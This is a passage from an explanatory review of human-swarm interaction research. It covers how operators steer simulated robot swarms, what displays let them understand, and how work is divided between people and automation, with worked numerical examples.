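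Brown and colleagues also had 33 people steer up to four simulated flocks, switching between them. In one condition the flocks were harder to keep on course. In another they were easier, but the operator could influence fewer members of each flock (40 instead of 70) and see fewer of them (2 instead of 20). People kept a similar number of flocks on course in both conditions, 1.72 and 1.48 on average, but reported a higher workload when they could influence and see fewer robots. Limited influence and visibility together seem to make the job harder even when the result is about the same, though the experiment can't separate their effects.

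Kolling, Sycara and colleagues (2013) compared selecting robots with placing beacons as ways to control simulated swarms of 50 to 200 robots. A selected group stays under the operator's control wherever it goes, while a beacon affects only the robots near it.

Suppose an operator wants the swarm to go around a collapsed staircase. A beacon placed there can redirect every robot that arrives, with no further work from the operator, for as long as it stays in place. With selection, the operator has to select and redirect each group as it reaches the staircase. But selection is easier when only one group needs a sequence of orders, because the operator doesn't have to place a new beacon for every step.

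The advantage of selection grew with the size of the swarm. Operators also used the behaviours in different proportions under the two methods, so the method seems to have changed their strategy. The human-controlled swarms fell short of the researchers' benchmarks for the task in all conditions.

The study doesn't show whether badly timed or misplaced commands caused these shortfalls. Selecting robots and placing beacons can both divide a swarm, because the robots they miss carry on with their old behaviour. A beacon that the operator has forgotten keeps dividing the swarm.

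### Commanding through a helper

In the 2026 herding experiment by Yadav and colleagues, the flock moves away from the helper as it would from a predator, so the helper should be likely to break the flock apart. A person steering it by joystick has to avoid driving it into the middle of the flock. With the short commands, a program handled this instead. To drive the flock, the program put the helper behind the animals, on the side away from the pen.

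The 24 participants got about 20 of the 25 simulated animals into the pen with the short commands and about 10 with the joystick. They did better when they told the helper what to do and left the exact movements to the program. They steered the same helper in both cases, so the result doesn't show that using a helper is better than commanding the flock members directly.

Participants also penned more animals when the flock held together strongly. The researchers had expected the short commands to help most with a loose flock, but found no significant evidence for this. Loose flocks did split during the trials, and even one stray could skew the program's estimate of the flock's centre. Yadav and colleagues changed the program to ignore groups of fewer than three.

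Ten of the 24 participants still preferred the joystick, and 14 suggested combining the two methods. Combining them would let an operator take over when the flock splits and the fixed commands are least suitable. The field had no obstacles and the program could always detect every animal, so the commands would probably work less well among buildings.

### The operator as a single point of failure

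The same freedom to take over can let an operator override a swarm that is doing well. *Human-Swarm Interaction as Shared Control* (Crandall, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) argues against treating the operator as the swarm's central controller. A swarm can lose several robots and still finish the job because no single robot is in charge. But if every robot obeys one person, a mistake by that person can affect them all. The operator becomes a single point of failure, especially when the operator has wrong information or can't keep track of the whole mission.

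One example is a simulated swarm of 100 robots modelled on honeybees looking for a new nest. The robots explore from a central hub. Any robot that finds a possible site returns to advertise it, and advertises better sites for longer. Others then inspect the site and may advertise it too. When enough robots have gathered at one site, the swarm moves there. A few robots with wrong information make little difference, because others check what they report.

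Without an operator, most of the robots chose the best site in eight of ten test environments. In the other two, most of them went to an acceptable site near the hub instead of a better one farther away, near traps and obstacles. An operator who knew about the better site could have helped. Crandall and colleagues therefore want to keep the operator but have the swarm treat the operator's input as one more piece of information, an approach they call shared control.

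For instance, an operator may learn that the hub is about to come under threat and place a beacon in a safer direction. If the beacon is too strong, the robots search only around it and may settle for a poor site nearby. If it is too weak, they may choose an excellent site that is still in the danger area. The researchers limited the beacons in their design in three ways:

- Each robot has a chance of ignoring a beacon, so some continue to explore elsewhere.
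- Beacons expire, so a distracted operator can't trap the swarm in one place.
- The operator has to wait before placing another one.

This wait serves the same purpose as neglect benevolence, but it doesn't depend on the operator's patience. The limits don't protect against every mistake, though. Crandall and colleagues admit that if an operator gives the whole swarm the wrong objective, the robots can't recognise it. The 2017 paper also contains no test with people, and its graphs of how fault tolerance falls as the operator's influence grows are hypothetical.

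### Testing shared control

Two years later, Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall tested this in *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*. They first simulated an operator who kept sending the honeybee swarm to one site regardless of what the robots reported. With strong beacons, this operator could make the swarm choose any site, however bad, but with weak beacons the swarm still often chose the best one. When traps surrounded the best site and the operator didn't know about them, the swarm lost at least 80 percent of its robots with strong beacons and no more than 21 percent with weak ones.

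The researchers then tested 36 people with 100 simulated robots. One group could have up to eight beacons in place at once, and a second group could have only one. A third group also had one beacon, but a program limited how many robots could follow the beacon until others had returned from that direction. Each person worked once with a correct map, once with a map that left out the best site, and once with a map that showed the wrong quality for most or all of the sites. The table shows how often the swarm chose the best site.

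| Operator's control | Correct map | Best site missing | Wrong qualities | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to eight beacons | 6 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 25 of 36 |
| One beacon | 11 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 22 of 36 |
| One beacon and limiting program | 9 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 18 of 36 |

Without an operator, the swarm chose the best site in 34 percent of simulations, so people helped overall. But the limiting program, which had worked well with simulated operators, had the worst total. The beacons also had the opposite effect from the one the single-point-of-failure argument suggests, since operators with a misleading map did best when they had the most influence.

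The simulated operator had stuck to its first choice, but people with eight beacons used them to explore and check the map. An operator's influence is therefore most dangerous when the operator doesn't learn from the robots' reports. Limiting that influence can also prevent a person from correcting a mistake.

Operators with eight beacons failed in six of the twelve trials with a correct map, and in four of those six the swarm made no decision within about 16 minutes. Across all maps, the swarm failed to decide in seven of 36 trials with eight beacons and in one of 36 with a single beacon. Ashcraft and colleagues explain that operators who constantly placed beacons, whether on many sites or on one, could prevent the swarm from reaching the agreement it needed.

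Each cell of the table contains only twelve trials, and the researchers found no significant difference between six and eleven successes with a correct map. But the best amount of influence depended significantly on the map's quality (p = 0.024). That amount is hard to set in advance because an operator rarely knows how good the map is.

### Do several operators make it worse?

All the experiments in this section had one operator at a time, so they don't directly test the effect of adding more. The answer that follows is an inference from their results.

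Suppose a swarm needs 20 seconds to settle after each order. One operator who gives an order every 30 seconds leaves it enough time. If a second operator also gives an order every 30 seconds, any two consecutive gaps between orders add up to 30 seconds, so at least one gap is shorter than 20 seconds. At least one of every two orders therefore interrupts the one before, even though each operator waits long enough between their own orders.

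The operators could take turns, but each would have to slow to one order every 40 seconds, so together they would give no more orders than one person could. A second operator adds attention but doesn't shorten the settling time, which depends on the swarm. Unlike the process losses described earlier, this limit applies even when two operators cooperate perfectly.

Giving each operator part of the swarm avoids this only if the parts don't interfere with each other. Kolling and colleagues conjecture that operators who steer through leaders will disturb each other's groups less than operators who switch a group from one behaviour to another, but that groups that follow leaders will need more frequent attention. They call for experiments to test this.

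The experiments by Patel and colleagues and by Miyauchi and colleagues come closest to a direct test. In both, one operator's command could delay another operator's robots, but neither experiment included a comparison with a single operator controlling the same robots.

A second operator may also help by taking over if the first loses contact or falls ill. But if both can command the whole swarm at any time, a serious mistake by either is enough to disrupt it. If each operator independently makes such a mistake in 5 percent of missions, nearly 10 percent of missions will contain at least one. It may therefore be safer for one operator to give the orders while the other checks the information behind them and stands by to take over.

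## What can an operator see and understand of a swarm?

In the swarm that Miyauchi and colleagues tested, some robots left the two groups to form a chain that kept the groups in contact. On a map, these robots look like stragglers. An operator who mistook them for stragglers and ordered them to rejoin the others would break the chain, and the groups would lose contact. The operator would know where every robot was but misunderstand what some of them were doing, and so would damage the swarm's coordination while trying to improve it.

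A map also leaves out much of what determines how the swarm will move next. In the earlier example of four robots driving side by side, the gap in the middle had grown to 3.4 metres when the operator sent a second order. On a screen, this looks like a slightly loose formation. Whether the formation stays together after the order depends on the 4-metre range within which the robots detect each other, which a map of positions doesn't show.

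Kolling and colleagues argue that operators have to observe the swarm's present state and predict its future state reasonably well. They suggest that displaying the attracting and repelling forces between robots might help operators who are familiar with such forces. In 2015, they found very little research on such displays.

### Summaries instead of positions

Sending every robot's position to the operator takes radio capacity, which swarms of cheap robots often lack. In *Robotic Swarm Connectivity with Human Operation and Bandwidth Limitations*, Nunnally, Walker and colleagues tested how much of this information people need. Their 25 participants guided 30 simulated robots around an open area with one coloured target in each of six regions. They had a map of the regions on paper but not on the screen, and had to work out which target lay in which region. They could send the robots towards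 a point or stop them. The robots misread directions and corrected each other's headings in the same way as those in Walker and colleagues' swarm.

Everyone completed a ten-minute trial with each of three displays:

- Full display: the position and heading of every robot, updated every half second.
- Summary display: the swarm's average position and heading, an ellipse for its shape and density, and a figure for how much the headings differed. It also gave the share of robots that sensed each target. Up to four robots could update their own positions every half second, so small groups that had broken away could still appear.
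- Single reports: one robot reported at each step, and the screen kept the last 21 reports. Some robots could appear several times in these reports and others not at all.

Operators did about as well with the summary as with the full display. With single reports they gave fewer commands (p < 0.03), probably because they had to wait for enough reports to see what the swarm was doing. The swarm was also less well connected. In their conference paper *Human Influence of Robotic Swarms with Bandwidth and Localization Issues*, Nunnally, Walker and colleagues (2012) drew the same conclusion about the three displays.

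Kolling and colleagues summarise the middle condition as the swarm's centre and average heading, but the operators also had the spread of the headings. From the spread, they could tell whether the robots had agreed on a direction, which an average can't show. If 15 robots head 60 degrees to the left and 15 head 60 degrees to the right, their average heading is straight ahead, even though no robot is going that way.

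The evidence that the summary is as good as the full display is also fairly narrow. The detailed results in the paper on connectivity cover the swarm's connections and the number of commands, not how many targets people matched to the right region. The area had no obstacles either, whereas in a building, a swarm that splits around a stairwell could have its average position inside it. But in another experiment, reported in *Human Control of Robot Swarms with Dynamic Leaders*, Walker, Amraii and colleagues (2014) found that operators who steered a swarm through leaders did just as well with restricted information.

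Some of Nunnally and colleagues' participants learned something about the swarm that wasn't in their instructions. The researchers had warned them that a new command could break up the swarm if the robots hadn't yet agreed on the last one, but swarms were better connected in trials with more commands (p < 0.001). Operators who gave many commands tended to send the robots to points near the middle of the swarm, which presumably drew them together. In Walker and colleagues' experiment with delayed commands, swarms were better connected when operators gave fewer commands. A heading command in that experiment sent all the robots in one direction instead of towards a point, so it couldn't draw them together, and operators had a separate command for that.

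### Recognising a pattern from a few robots

Brown and colleagues argue that people perceive a swarm mainly through its overall pattern. Their simulated swarm of 100 robots could travel as a flock or circle in a ring. They judged that an observer could easily tell which it was doing by watching 20 robots for two time steps, or only two robots for 20 steps. Robots follow nearly straight paths in a flock and curved paths in a ring. A simple statistical program also classified the pattern accurately from a few robots' turning rates and numbers of neighbours.

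The researchers didn't test whether other people could do this. Choosing between two known patterns is also easier than noticing a problem nobody has described in advance.

Looking takes time away from commanding. Brown and colleagues add this observation time (OT) to the fan-out formula, which in their version gives the number of separate flocks that one person can manage:

FO = 1 + NT/(IT + OT)

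Suppose a flock stays on course for 23 seconds without attention and takes 5 seconds to correct. If the operator can see its state at a glance, the formula gives 1 + 23/5 = 5.6 flocks. If the operator first needs 5 seconds to work out where the flock is heading, the formula gives 1 + 23/10 = 3.3. Watching for longer doesn't always improve the estimate of the flock's heading, because the flock keeps turning and older sightings become outdated.

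### Predicting the effect of a command

An operator who recognises a pattern still can't necessarily predict what the swarm will do after the next command. Kolling and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment in which people directed a simulated swarm among obstacles. Participants chose whether the robots would spread out or gather at one point, aiming to cover as much of the area as possible. Over 50 trials, they improved from about 60 percent correct to 80 percent, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

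In *Abstraction of analytical models from cognitive models of human control*, Sycara, Lebiere and colleagues (2015) used the task to build a computer model of how people learn it, with data from 48 people who each controlled 20 robots online. Participants saw the results of both behaviours in ten practice trials, but only the result of the one they chose in each of the next 50 trials.

Gathering was usually better when the robots started far apart, because they covered a lot of ground on the way in, and spreading out was usually better when they started close together. Participants could do well by learning this rule about starting positions, without imagining how the robots would move. Participants generally ignored the obstacles, which made little difference in this task but could matter a great deal in a building with blocked corridors. Most of their errors came when both behaviours would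 have covered similar areas, so a wrong choice often reduced coverage only slightly.

All participants saw nearly the same trials in the same order, so some of the improvement may have come from the later trials being easier. Ten of the last 20 were slightly altered repeats of the practice trials, for which participants had already seen the results of both commands. On a real mission, operators rarely find out what the other command would have done, so they would probably learn more slowly.

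Software can do some of the predicting. In Walker and colleagues' experiment, operators with a 10-second delay in each direction and a predictive display found almost as many targets as operators with no delay. In the regions with the most targets, operators covered 1.47 square metres per second without delay, 0.98 with delay, and 1.24 with delay and the predictive display. The researchers compared each delayed condition with the one without delay, but they don't report whether the two delayed conditions differed significantly from each other.

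The display drew a lighter copy of each robot 10 metres ahead, where it would be in 20 seconds if it kept its current heading and speed. If the operator had already sent a new order, the projection ran only until the robots would receive it. Kolling and colleagues say the display took the swarm's dynamics into account, but it ignored how the robots correct each other's headings.

In the example with four robots, robot A misreads the order and sets off 30 degrees to the left. The display would place it 5 metres to the left of its intended path after 20 seconds. If A keeps averaging its heading with its neighbour's, it ends up only about 1.7 metres to the left. An operator who trusts the projection might correct an error that the robots are already correcting. A display that included the averaging rule in its projection would prevent this mistake if it started from accurate headings.

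### Working without a map

The participants in these experiments could see at least some kind of overview. Kapellmann-Zafra, Salomons and colleagues (2016) removed it in *Human-Robot Swarm Interaction with Limited Situational Awareness*. They placed 25 simulated miniature robots in a 4 by 3 metre arena, which two walls divided into three areas connected only at the ends. The robots' task was to gather in one cluster, but they formed separate clusters because they couldn't see each other through the walls.

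The operator had ten minutes to bring as many robots as possible into one cluster. The interface connected the operator to one randomly chosen robot at a time and could show either that robot's sensor readings or a small still picture from its camera. The operator could drive this robot and switch it, along with all the robots connected to it, between gathering, following another robot, and stopping for a count. The operator had seen a picture of the arena beforehand but was not shown where the robots were during the trial.

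The table gives the average percentage of robots in the largest cluster at the end of each trial.

| Operators | First trial | Second trial | Third trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 untrained people without an overview | 45 | 53 | 51 |
| 16 untrained people with an overview in the first trial only | 90 | 49 | 59 |
| 3 people with an hour's training, no overview | 69 | 65 | 57 |
| 3 experts from the development team, no overview | 76 | 80 | 99 |

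Without an operator, the largest cluster contained 42 percent of the robots. The untrained operators did slightly better than that in their final trial. But across all their trials without an overview, they did not do significantly better than a program that used no information from the robots and sent random commands in the same proportions as the human operators. Whatever the untrained operators learned from the cameras and sensors made no measurable difference to the result.

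When untrained people could see the whole swarm, they gathered 90 percent of the robots, about as many as gathered without human control in an arena without walls. The controls were therefore good enough, and the difficulty was working out where the robots were. People who had seen the whole swarm once did no better in later trials without an overview than people who hadn't.

The experts read the sensors more often and spent less time driving robots. They waited an average of 43 seconds before their first command, while untrained people without an overview waited 3 to 6 seconds. The longer wait gave the robots time to form local clusters, which were easier to lead than scattered robots. But there were only three experts, and they had worked on the system. The three people with an hour's training also beat the random program, but by a smaller margin, and their results got worse from one trial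 to the next.

The study tested one operator at a time. Adding a second untrained operator would probably have led to more commands without a better understanding of the swarm, unless the two could combine what they saw into a shared map.

### What a summary can hide

An overview can still hide the one robot that needs help. Suppose 30 robots drive 15 metres down a hall and one gets stuck at the start. The stuck robot shifts the swarm's average position back by only half a metre. If the standard deviation of the robots' positions along the hall is normally 3 metres, it rises to about 4 metres. The operator might notice this change, but it would look the same if the whole swarm had spread out slightly. If the stuck robot is also facing sideways, the average heading changes by 2 degrees.

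According to *Mixed-Granularity Human-Swarm Interaction* (2019), an operator who treats the swarm as a single unit can control many robots with a few commands, but can't deal with individual failures or poorly assigned tasks. Hunt and colleagues likewise point out that heat maps and other summaries can reduce workload, but that operators often still need access to single robots to find a fault.

A display can combine a summary with a list of exceptions, such as robots that have stopped moving or lost contact. As in the experiments where robots reported their own difficulties, the operator doesn't have to find every problem by eye. Sound and touch can also draw attention to a change. Kolling and colleagues describe a 2009 study in which 16 people responded faster to information about a swarm when they received it through several senses.

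Alerts work only for faults the designers thought of. A robot with dirt on its camera may keep moving with the others and report that it has found no one. The operator would see the problem in the robot's camera picture, but not in a summary or a full map of positions. The operator therefore needs a quick way to inspect individual robots and a reason to check some that seem to work normally.

### When the swarm changes size

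Robots fail, leave for other jobs or join a mission late, so the number of robots an operator has to follow can change. Hunt and colleagues' clips of vanishing drones came from two 2026 studies of how such changes affect workload and accuracy. Swarm size changed between clips, and the researchers compared the results with those from clips where the size had stayed the same.

The first study had 16 participants and swarms of 4 to 20 drones, which grew or shrank by at most two drones from one clip to the next. As mentioned earlier, workload tended to stay high after a small decrease in swarm size. After a small increase, participants generally reported workload no higher than in the comparison clips. The researchers suggest that effort from the larger swarm carries over when the number of drones falls, while gradual growth gives people time to adjust.

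The second study had 18 participants, swarms of 8 to 24 drones and larger changes in swarm size. Changes of four drones gave a similar pattern for workload. With changes of eight or more, the differences in workload faded, but people identified the missing drone less often after a large increase and more often after a large decrease.

Hunt and colleagues think a large change may reset the operator's state of mind, but they did not measure this directly. Participants' comments only partly fit the idea of lingering effort, since several described relief when the number fell. The paper reports no significance tests, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

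The clips lasted only seven seconds, people rated their own workload, and nobody had to command the drones. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software could do most of this monitoring, leaving operators to assign tasks and deal with unfamiliar problems. They still recommend that designers consider adding robots gradually and using larger changes to clear leftover workload. That advice seems premature, especially for large increases, which reduced accuracy. A safer conclusion is that losing two drones may not immediately make the operator's job easier.

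### Trust, transparency and underload

An operator who doesn't understand what a swarm is doing still has to decide whether to leave it alone. Trust is useful only if it matches how reliable the swarm is in that situation. Suppose a swarm picks the better of two routes in 80 cases out of 100. An operator who corrects 15 of the 20 bad choices but also overrules 10 good ones raises the number of good choices to 85. If the same operator overrules 20 good ones, the number drops to 75, which is worse than if the operator had never intervened.

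*Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) is about estimating a person's trust in an autonomous system, and *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm* (2026) is about how people perceive swarms. Because a swarm can look competent while making a bad choice, the operator in the routes example needs a way to tell the bad choices from the good ones, which is more specific than a high or low level of trust.

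A transparent display helps by showing what the robots are trying to do and why. If it labelled the robots in a communication chain as relays, the operator would have a reason to leave them in place. In the earlier experiment on timing, displays of the robots' progress towards agreement helped people choose when to act. More explanation isn't always better, though, because the operator has to read it while the swarm keeps moving.

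Testing a display requires checking what operators have understood. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for measuring situation awareness in human-swarm studies. Its participants used a tablet to guide a swarm towards a target while marking hazards that the robots didn't know about. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, an established method, researchers pause a simulation and ask questions with answers they can check. This can reveal misunderstandings that a self-rating would miss, such as an operator's mistaken belief that all the robots are still connected.

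If a swarm needs little help and its display is easy to read, the operator may have too little to do. Hunt and colleagues note that such underload can harm engagement and vigilance, and they cite drone-control research in which people performed better when their workload varied than when it stayed constant. Their own participants had a new clip to judge every few seconds, so the experiment didn't test how operators perform after an uneventful hour.

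A second operator can make underload worse. If a swarm needs attention six times an hour, a lone operator acts every 10 minutes on average. Two operators who share the work each act every 20 minutes, and both have to stay alert in between. Taking turns may be better, since one can rest while the other watches.

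## How is work divided between the operator and the robots?

Engineers use the term function allocation for deciding which jobs the robots do themselves and which they leave to people. An operator can have too much or too little to do, depending on that decision. It also affects how useful a second operator can be, because another person can only help with the jobs left to people.

### Fitts's list

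In 1951, the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues published a report on air traffic control that compared people with machines.

| People do better at | Machines do better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint sights and sounds | Responding quickly and applying force smoothly |
| Recognising patterns | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising | Storing information briefly and then erasing it |
| Remembering a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Calculating and reasoning deductively |
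| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Engineers later nicknamed the list MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a critical history on safety researcher Sidney Dekker's website, treats the list as part of a wider effort to make people perform as reliably as machines.

Under the list, the twenty robots in the damaged office building drive, map and record which rooms they have searched. The operator recognises victims in the camera images, judges whether a room is safe for a rescue crew, and improvises when a robot gets stuck.

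Some entries are out of date, since computers now store far more than anyone can remember and can recognise many patterns. But even an updated list would leave out the number of robots. Suppose an operator recognises 90 percent of the victims in the pictures they look at, and a detection program recognises 70 percent. If there are twenty cameras and the operator looks at the right picture in time for only half of the victims, the operator finds 45 percent of them. The program finds 70 percent because it checks every picture, even though it is worse than the operator at recognising victims.

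### Ten levels of automation

Fitts's list assigns each task to either the person or the machine. In a 1978 report on remotely operated undersea vehicles, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described a scale of ten ways for a person and a machine to share a decision. The table applies their scale to the decision of which wing of the office building the robots should search next.

| Level | How the robots get their next wing |
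|---|---|
| 1 | The operator chooses without help |
| 2 | A program lists all the options and the operator chooses |
| 3 | The program narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | The program recommends one wing |
| 5 | The program sends the robots to that wing if the operator approves |
| 6 | The program sends them unless the operator objects within a set time |
| 7 | The program sends them and then informs the operator |
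| 8 | The program sends them and informs the operator only on request |
| 9 | The program sends them and determines whether to inform the operator |
| 10 | The program chooses and acts, ignoring the operator |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters a lot when the operator is busy. Suppose the robots need a new wing after every ten minutes of searching, and the operator takes two minutes to answer. At level 5, the robots are idle for two minutes in every twelve, or 17 percent of the time. At level 6 with a 30-second limit, they are idle for about 5 percent of the time, but the operator will usually be too late to stop a bad choice.

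The scale describes the options but does not show which is best. It also applies to one decision at a time, and a search involves many. For example, the robots can steer around desks at level 10 while the operator decides at level 1 whether a rescue crew may enter.

### Four stages

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split a task into four stages in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000). Each stage can have its own level of automation.

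| Stage | In the search | With little automation | With much automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Getting useful pictures | The operator points each camera | The robots point their own cameras |
| Analysing it | Recognising a victim | The operator examines every picture | A program highlights likely victims |
| Deciding | Choosing whom to rescue first | The operator chooses | A program chooses |
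| Acting | Guiding the crew there | The operator drives a robot ahead of the crew | A robot leads the crew by itself |

The three methods divide the work of spotting victims differently. Fitts's list leaves it to the operator, because people were better at recognising patterns. With the ten levels, a designer might choose level 4, so that a program suggests where the victims are and the operator marks them. With the four stages, the designer can automate the information gathering and most of the analysis but leave the rescue decision to a person.

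That last division limits the damage from a wrong analysis. If the program mistakes a coat for a person, the operator loses only a few seconds checking the picture, whereas a program that also decided where the crew goes would send them through a damaged building for nothing.

Parasuraman and colleagues choose between such designs by first considering the effects on the operator: workload, situation awareness, loss of skill, and complacency, which means trusting the machine too readily. They then consider how reliable the automation is and how harmful its mistakes would be.

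Researchers have also set different levels of autonomy for different parts of a swarm's job. Kolling and colleagues describe a 2012 system, tested on patrolling and pursuit, with separate options for each control task. Operators improved the swarm's performance somewhat, but the researchers concluded that combining human and swarm autonomy needed much more work.

### Coordination and decisions

A single level for a whole swarm combines two design choices: how much the robots coordinate among themselves and how much they decide about the mission. Kolling and colleagues credit this distinction to a 2004 paper by Mary Cummings. In the office building, the two choices give four possible designs.

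| | Operator chooses the wing | Software chooses the wing |
|---|---|---|
| Operator coordinates the robots | The operator picks the east wing and sends each robot to a room | A program picks the east wing and the operator sends each robot to a room |
| Robots coordinate themselves | The operator picks the east wing and the robots divide the rooms | The robots pick the east wing and divide the rooms |

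If the operator picks the wing and the robots divide the rooms among themselves, twenty robots need only one order. They need twenty if a program picks the wing and the operator assigns the rooms, and the operator then has no say in which wing is searched. A single scale of automation would put both designs somewhere in the middle. For the same reason, Kolling and colleagues' placement of swarms at level 7 or higher doesn't show how much the operator decides.

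Much of a swarm's autonomy only coordinates the robots. According to Kolling and colleagues, this autonomy doesn't necessarily change what information the operator can get or how involved the operator is in decisions, but it can still indirectly affect the operator's situation awareness.

An operator who sends each robot to a room has to study the map and remembers why each robot is where it is. If the robots divide the rooms themselves, the operator has the same map but less reason to study it until something goes wrong. A swarm may make this worse, because no robot has a plan for the whole group that the operator could look up.

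The best evidence comes from the 24-robot path-planning experiment, which used a multi-robot team rather than a swarm. Wang and colleagues cite a 1995 study in which people who controlled their own viewpoint learned the layout of a simulated environment faster than passive observers. This finding suggested that operators who set waypoints would mark victims more accurately than those whose robots planned their own paths.

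The opposite happened, although the operators with self-planning robots took longer to mark victims and missed more of the victims who appeared on camera. Wang and colleagues suggest that these operators' lower mental load may have hidden their poorer knowledge of the building. Alternatively, people who constantly switch between robots may learn the building just as well without steering the robots.

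The researchers inferred the operators' awareness from these measures and didn't test what the operators knew. Their planner both kept the robots apart and chose where to search, so the experiment can't separate the effects of automating coordination from those of automating decisions.

### Measuring the parts of a search

In 2009, Huadong Wang, Michael Lewis and colleagues took a more direct approach to choosing what to automate. In *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots*, they split the simulated urban search task into exploration and perceptual search, and tested how people coped with each part when they had 4, 8 or 12 robots. There were three conditions:

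- Full task: participants directed the robots and used the cameras to look for victims.
- Exploration: participants directed the robots to cover as wide an area as possible, without looking for victims.
- Perceptual search: participants looked for victims by controlling the cameras, while the robots followed fixed paths.

The researchers chose fixed paths similar to those that people had produced in the other two conditions. Otherwise, the people doing perceptual search might have found more victims just because their robots took better routes.

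In the full task, performance rose when the number of robots increased from four to eight, then fell when it increased to twelve. *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search* (2010), a journal article from the same research group, reports that full-task operators with twelve robots explored about as much ground as people who only explored, but found half as many victims as people who only searched.

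Wang and colleagues also report that operators had a similar workload in the full task and in exploration alone, while perceptual search alone was substantially easier. Removing the search for victims therefore helped very little, but removing navigation doubled the number of victims found with twelve robots. The 2010 article concludes that navigation limited how many robots a person could manage and was the best candidate for automation.

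Suppose an operator has 100 units of attention. Navigating each robot takes 6 units, and watching its camera properly takes 5. The operator navigates first and uses what is left to watch the cameras.

| Robots | Needed for navigation | Needed for cameras | Left for cameras in the full task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 20 | 20, as needed |
| 8 | 48 | 40 | 40, as needed |
| 12 | 72 | 60 | 28 |

If the number of victims found depends on how much attention the operator gives the cameras, the full-task operator finds the most victims with eight robots. With twelve, this operator has less than half the camera time of someone who only searches. I chose these numbers to fit the pattern, but the real operators also seem to have put navigation first, since adding the search barely reduced the area they explored.

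In the same example with 24 robots, neither a second operator nor automated navigation would be enough alone. Navigation and cameras together take 264 units, more than the 200 that two operators have. If the robots navigate by themselves, the cameras still take 120 units, which is too much for one operator but not for two.

Wang and colleagues automated navigation in their 24-robot experiment partly because of the 2009 result. They also noted that navigation involves weak dependence between robots, which makes it more complex for the operator.

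People didn't have time to choose good routes for 24 robots, and pairs of operators did better when the robots planned their own. A designer using Fitts's list could still have given route planning to people, because they could use the camera pictures and their sense of the building to choose routes with good views, while the planner had only a map from laser scans.

After that change, watching the cameras became the main difficulty. Software that detects people in pictures might now do much of this work, so repeating the 2009 experiment with current robots could reveal a different bottleneck. Testing each part separately would still be useful, at least for robots as independent as these. In a swarm, removing one part without changing the others may be harder.

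### Giving the swarm a goal

Operators can also specify what they want from the whole group and leave the rest to the robots. Meyer, Prabhakar and colleagues describe such an interface for a true swarm in *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022). The operator draws on a map, using blue for areas worth exploring and green for areas to avoid. Every robot receives the whole drawing and works out its own path.

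The robots use a method called ergodic coverage, in which the share of time the swarm spends in each area matches the importance the operator gave that area. To do this, they exchange estimates of where the swarm has already been.

Suppose the operator's drawing gives the east wing three quarters of the importance and the west wing one quarter. In ten minutes, twenty robots have 200 robot-minutes, so they should spend about 150 in the east wing and 50 in the west. If ten robots fail at the start, the remaining ten should spend about 75 in the east wing and 25 in the west. The search is less thorough, but the operator doesn't have to change the drawing.

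Meyer and colleagues call such a command scale-invariant because it doesn't depend on the number of robots. It also stays active until the operator changes it, which leaves them time for other work. Meyer and colleagues demonstrated the system with up to 50 simulated robots and with a smaller group in the field.

An earlier system from 2015 also let operators draw areas, but it divided the map into a separate region for each robot. Meyer and colleagues' robots can go anywhere on the map, so nobody has to reassign regions when a robot fails. Their swarm also doesn't depend on a few leaders that might break down.

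The robots handle the coordination, and the operator decides which areas matter. Meyer and colleagues point out that different operators can draw different maps from the same information. With two operators, someone therefore has to decide whose map the swarm follows.

The operator's workload can grow with the number of robots even when the number of commands stays the same. If fifty robots follow one drawing, for example, they still send back fifty camera pictures. Sycara and Lewis classify identifying victims and approving targets as work that grows in proportion to the number of robots.

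### The hardest jobs remain

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. These tasks may be the hardest, and they don't necessarily form a sensible job. The operator also has to monitor the automation and take over when it fails, while getting less practice at the work.

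The fan-out formula shows how this could affect a robot team. Suppose each robot runs for 10 minutes before getting stuck. Half of the cases take 30 seconds to fix and half take 90 seconds, so the average is one minute. The formula gives 1 + 10/1 = 11 robots.

Suppose the robots learn to fix the easy cases instantly. Each robot then calls for help only every 20 minutes, but every call takes 90 seconds. The calls have halved, but the operator's work on each robot has fallen by only a quarter. The fan-out rises to 1 + 20/1.5, or about 14. If the operator is out of practice and needs three minutes per call, the fan-out is only about 8, lower than before the robots improved.

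A designer can't estimate the benefit of having robots solve easy problems by counting how many fewer calls the operator gets, though that isn't a reason to leave those problems to the operator. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may require the most investment in training, because operators so rarely have to step in.

### Moving a task changes the job

Dekker and Woods (2002) argue in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* that a designer can't move a task from a person to a machine and leave everything else unchanged, because automation transforms how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They would therefore ask of people and machines, "How do we make them get along together?" rather than who does what.

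A program that detects victims, for example, is meant to take over the job of watching the cameras, but it also creates new work for the operator. Suppose it flags 60 possible victims in a 25-minute search, of whom six are real, and each takes 30 seconds to check. The operator now has 30 minutes of checking to do. The operator also has to learn when the program tends to be wrong and decide whether to look for victims it has missed.

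A second operator could take over some of the checking, but the two would then need to agree on who checks which alert. The program would therefore also change how the operators work together.

### In defence of levels

Defenders of levels of automation can reply that they never assumed a simple exchange of tasks. Parasuraman and colleagues wrote in 2000 that automation changes human activity and can create new coordination demands, so they judge a design by its effects on the operator. In the example with 60 alerts, a designer using their method should reject the program if a trial shows that checking alerts takes longer than watching the cameras.

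Designers must also decide who does what. A general aim of cooperation doesn't settle, for example, whether a robot may enter a damaged room without permission. Defenders of Fitts's list add that it is a simple approximation that captures the main pattern, and that some of the problems Bainbridge later described already appear in the 1951 report.

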